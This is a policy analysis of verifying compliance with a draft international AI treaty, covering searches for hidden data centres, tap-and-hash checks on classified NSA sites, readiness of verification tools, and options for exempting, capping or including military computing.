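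Monitoring known sites is the easier task, and it stays fairly easy as the permitted amount of computing falls. Inspectors can monitor each chip and, as a last resort, cut the power. Tracking new chips should also keep working, because nobody can yet build a secret factory for advanced ones. The search for hidden sites fails first. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and that 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100. The draft allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in each country.

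Those figures cover data centres that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a government concealing a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although the larger sizes would be difficult to hide. The search would also get harder each year, because better algorithms let smaller sites do the same work.

The draft therefore restricts research on better algorithms, but counting chips does little to enforce this, because much of the research needs fewer than the 16 H100s that the draft lets anyone keep without inspection. In a June 2026 paper, Scher lists 28 ways to check or support restrictions on research and concludes that whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be best at exposing covert projects. Some of the measures require few resources. In 1973 the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's legal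 charter, and a president could give a similar order about treaty breaches.

Scher also proposes a check on small secret projects, which would eventually need a big cluster to test their ideas at full scale. If inspectors monitored all the big clusters, they could review the code for each training run and ask where an unfamiliar method had come from. An agency with its own hidden or exempt data centre would never face that review. Whistleblowers and interviews will also become less useful as AI does more of the research, because a secret project will need fewer scientists.

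### Checking a classified data centre

Suppose the NSA declares a data centre where a model summarises intercepted messages. China wants to be sure that nobody there is training a forbidden model, but the NSA will not let Chinese officials see the messages, the model or the questions its analysts ask. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, MIRI working draft) describes how equipment added to an existing data centre might satisfy both sides. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) analyses many of the same components.

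Inspectors would first install network taps, simple devices that copy the data passing through the wiring between chips. They would also have to monitor who entered and left, because a technician could disconnect a tap or run a cable around it.

Each tap would convert the traffic into hashes, which are short strings of characters calculated from the data. Even a tiny change to the data gives a completely different hash, and it is impractical to work out the data from its hash. China would receive only the hashes, while the NSA would keep the data. The NSA would also get a copy of everything the tap transmitted, so it could check that no secrets were leaving with the hashes.

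Later, China would pick some of the hashes at random, and the NSA would have to produce the data behind them. It could not substitute innocent data, because the hashes would not match. The data and a copy of the model would go into a sealed group of computers with no outside connection. These would repeat the calculation, confirm that the result was nearly the same, and check whether the treaty allowed the calculation. They would output only an answer in an agreed format, such as "permitted" or "not permitted". Operators would then wipe the computers' memory.

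China would need few samples to catch a large violation. If 1% of the recorded work were forbidden, 300 random samples would have a 95% chance of including some of it. If only 0.1% were forbidden, that chance would fall to 26%, and China would need about 3,000 samples to raise it to 95%. These figures assume that the taps recorded everything and that the tests identify forbidden work correctly. As a further check, Baker and colleagues suggest using power meters and other sensors to estimate the chips' total work. If the declared work made up only 70% of that total, the NSA would have to account for the rest.

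Both governments would have to trust the sealed computers. China would worry that the NSA had rigged them, and the NSA would worry that China was using them to steal its secrets. Baker and colleagues describe one arrangement in which the inspecting side supplies and runs the computers, while the host controls the room, blocks radio signals and checks what the operators take out of it. Cankaya proposes repeating the important calculations on separate equipment and comparing the results, to avoid relying on either side's chips alone. Harack and colleagues propose a whole data centre that both sides have verified, and discuss putting it in a neutral place. An intelligence agency would probably refuse to send intercepted messages there, so a sealed room on its own site seems more realistic.

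Verification would be harder if the NSA used the same chips for AI and code-breaking, because it could disguise forbidden training as code-breaking. Samples of the code-breaking would therefore have to go into the sealed room too, and few agencies would accept that. Keeping the two kinds of work apart would be easier. The draft treaty would have governments avoid housing AI chips alongside unrelated computers, and Harack and colleagues advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible.

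Chemical weapons inspectors already enter secret buildings under rules called managed access. The host country may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical tests to checking whether banned substances are present, and ask inspectors to choose rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If it refuses access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying.

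These rules would work well for counting chips. Inspectors could walk past covered screens, identify the servers and trace the cables without reading any data. Managed access is less helpful for finding out what the chips are doing, because it lets a chemical plant log off its computers, and those are what an AI inspector needs to check. Like the restricted chemical test, the sealed room would take in a sample and give back a yes or no.

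Under a cruder method in the draft, inspectors can require slow connections between chips. With current techniques, chips need to exchange far more data to train a large model than to run one, so a site with slow connections can run finished models but struggles to train new ones. This method would reveal even less, because inspectors would look mainly at cables instead of analysts' questions. It might suit an agency that only runs finished models, but it will become less reliable as developers get better at training over slow connections.

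### How ready the tools are

Baker and colleagues sort verification tools into six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. Three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. States could start using these with little preparation, but nobody knows how reliable they would be against a small, carefully chosen team. The other three are security features inside chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. A determined government could probably get around all three until engineers develop them much further.

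Security features inside the chips have the worst problems. A hardware expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken the security of every dedicated security module they had obtained. Replacing four million insecure chips could cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors can be added to existing chips, but the most thorough taps would require redesigning the hardware next to each chip. The analysis covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so it is less useful for a small classified site.

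Harack and colleagues assumed the hardest case, in which a treaty has to cover secret AI work by armies and intelligence agencies. They concluded in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Even then, they expected only limited verification of AI in weapons. If governments had begun at once, the tools would be ready in about 2030, around when superintelligence arrives in the AI Futures Project's scenario in which no deal is reached.

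Cankaya hopes to move faster by using parts that already exist. The system should take weeks or months to install and add less than 10% to the cost of the hardware, ideally less than 1%. But the design is still on paper, and Cankaya is asking specialists to find mistakes in it before anyone tries to defeat it in a laboratory.

The design also needs a procedure for failed checks. A hash might not match because the NSA cheated, the software misjudged an unusual case or a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory. If China treated every mismatch as cheating, false alarms would soon wreck the agreement, but if it accepted every excuse, the NSA could pass off cheating as a malfunction. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks and perhaps a temporary shutdown. At an intelligence site, each step could expose more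 secrets, so the agency might stop cooperating even if it had not cheated.

### Exempt, cap or include

Negotiators could treat military and intelligence computing in three ways.

| Design | What states reveal | Main opening for cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt it | Little or nothing | Moving forbidden training to an exempt site |
| Cap it | Number, type and location of chips | Training within the allowance, or adding hidden chips to it |
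| Include it | The above, plus training code and samples of secret work | Weaker access at sensitive sites |

**An exemption** for military and intelligence sites would be the easiest design to sign, since most AI laws already have one. It might do little harm in an agreement about how companies test and release products. But it would defeat a strict limit on training, because a government could openly move chips and researchers to a military base and break the limit there, and its rivals would have no right to object. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed, 100,000 H100s on such a base could exceed the draft's training limit in under three hours.

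**A cap** would let each government keep a fixed number of chips whose work nobody inspected. Nuclear inspections offer a rough precedent. A state may withdraw uranium from inspection for a military purpose other than weapons, such as submarine fuel, but must keep the IAEA informed of the total amount. Inspectors could check a cap on chips under managed access, without seeing any data. But the United States would have to reveal the size of its agencies' AI systems, which it now hides within budget totals, and China would learn which sites to target in a war.

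The right size for the allowance depends on the training limit. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training only above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the draft's limit.

| Uninspected chips (H100e) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 days | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | 117 days |

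An agency probably needs hundreds to thousands of chips to adapt and run a commercial model for classified work. Under the draft's strict limit, any allowance of that size would let it break the ban within a few months at most. Under the looser limit, 1,000 chips would pose almost no danger at first and would add little to what a cheater could already hide, since a secret site with 10,000 H100-equivalent chips might escape detection. But the allowance would have to shrink as algorithms improved, and the guards, engineers and deliveries at a permitted site could provide cover for a larger project.

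The draft treaty takes the **full inclusion** approach, which would disrupt ordinary intelligence work less than it might seem. An agency could run existing models and would need no approval for training below 10^22 FLOP. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for each word fragment. An agency could therefore adapt a model with 100 billion weights on about 17 billion fragments, or the text of more than 100,000 books, before it had to report anything.

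Larger runs would be much more awkward, because the agency would have to give the treaty's technical body supervised access to all its training code and data, with rules against copying. The body could also ask for copies of the model. One article of the draft prevents governments from gaining access to models they did not train, but another requires the body to pass everything it receives to Washington and Beijing unfiltered. Negotiators would have to settle which article takes precedence before any agency handed over a model trained on intercepted messages.

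For sensitive sites, the draft offers more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors. This concession could weaken verification where suspicion is greatest, because Cankaya's automated system depends on close physical monitoring. Guards from several countries might help. The draft also requires chips to be switched off if inspectors cannot verify their use. But either government can veto the technical body's decisions, so the United States could presumably block an order to switch off the NSA's chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other parties might consider special treatment for some sites unfair.

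A limit as strict as 10^24 FLOP is workable only with full inclusion, and the tools for that are not ready. A looser agreement could begin earlier with a small cap, which inspectors could check mainly by counting chips. It could then add checks on secret work if the sealed-room methods prove reliable.

### Agencies that inspect and are inspected

Under the draft treaty, the technical body would have no spies of its own and would rely on what national intelligence agencies chose to share. The United States and China would also each run their own verification effort. The NSA could be searching for hidden Chinese data centres while Chinese inspectors examined the NSA's. If the NSA wanted looser limits, it would have a motive to exaggerate Chinese cheating. It might also withhold good evidence to protect a source, and it would know how to hide a site from the methods it used itself.

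Baker and colleagues answer part of this objection. Rival agencies would check each other's programmes, so none would judge its own. A third country with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States to catch China cheating, and on China to catch the United States, since each would gain from exposing the other. This is persuasive as long as both governments want the agreement to work. If both had secret programmes they valued more than the agreement, each might keep quiet about the other's. The draft also gives the two of them control of the council that would hear any complaint.

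Exaggeration by intelligence agencies is easier to deal with if inspectors can visit sites, as they did in Iraq before the 2003 invasion, when they correctly contradicted the agencies. Governments can also separate inspection from intelligence work. The United States did this in 1988, when it created the On-Site Inspection Agency to carry out inspections under the INF Treaty instead of giving the work to the CIA. Baker and colleagues suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. A host country may find such bodies easier to trust, but they take time to set up and still need tips from intelligence agencies.

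Whistleblowers could report what their agency was hiding, and the draft gives them very broad protection. It covers anyone who gives credible information about a violation to the treaty organisation or to any government that has joined. It bans prosecution, cancels nondisclosure agreements that would prevent such reports, and offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. An NSA engineer could legally tell Chinese officials about a secret American training run. Congress would be very unlikely to accept that, since American law now directs such complaints to inspectors general and the intelligence committees. A narrower channel, in which staff could privately answer a few agreed questions from inspectors, would have a better chance. Even then, an engineer in a Chinese state laboratory would probably take a much greater risk than one at the NSA, so American officials might fear that the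 channel would mostly expose their own side.
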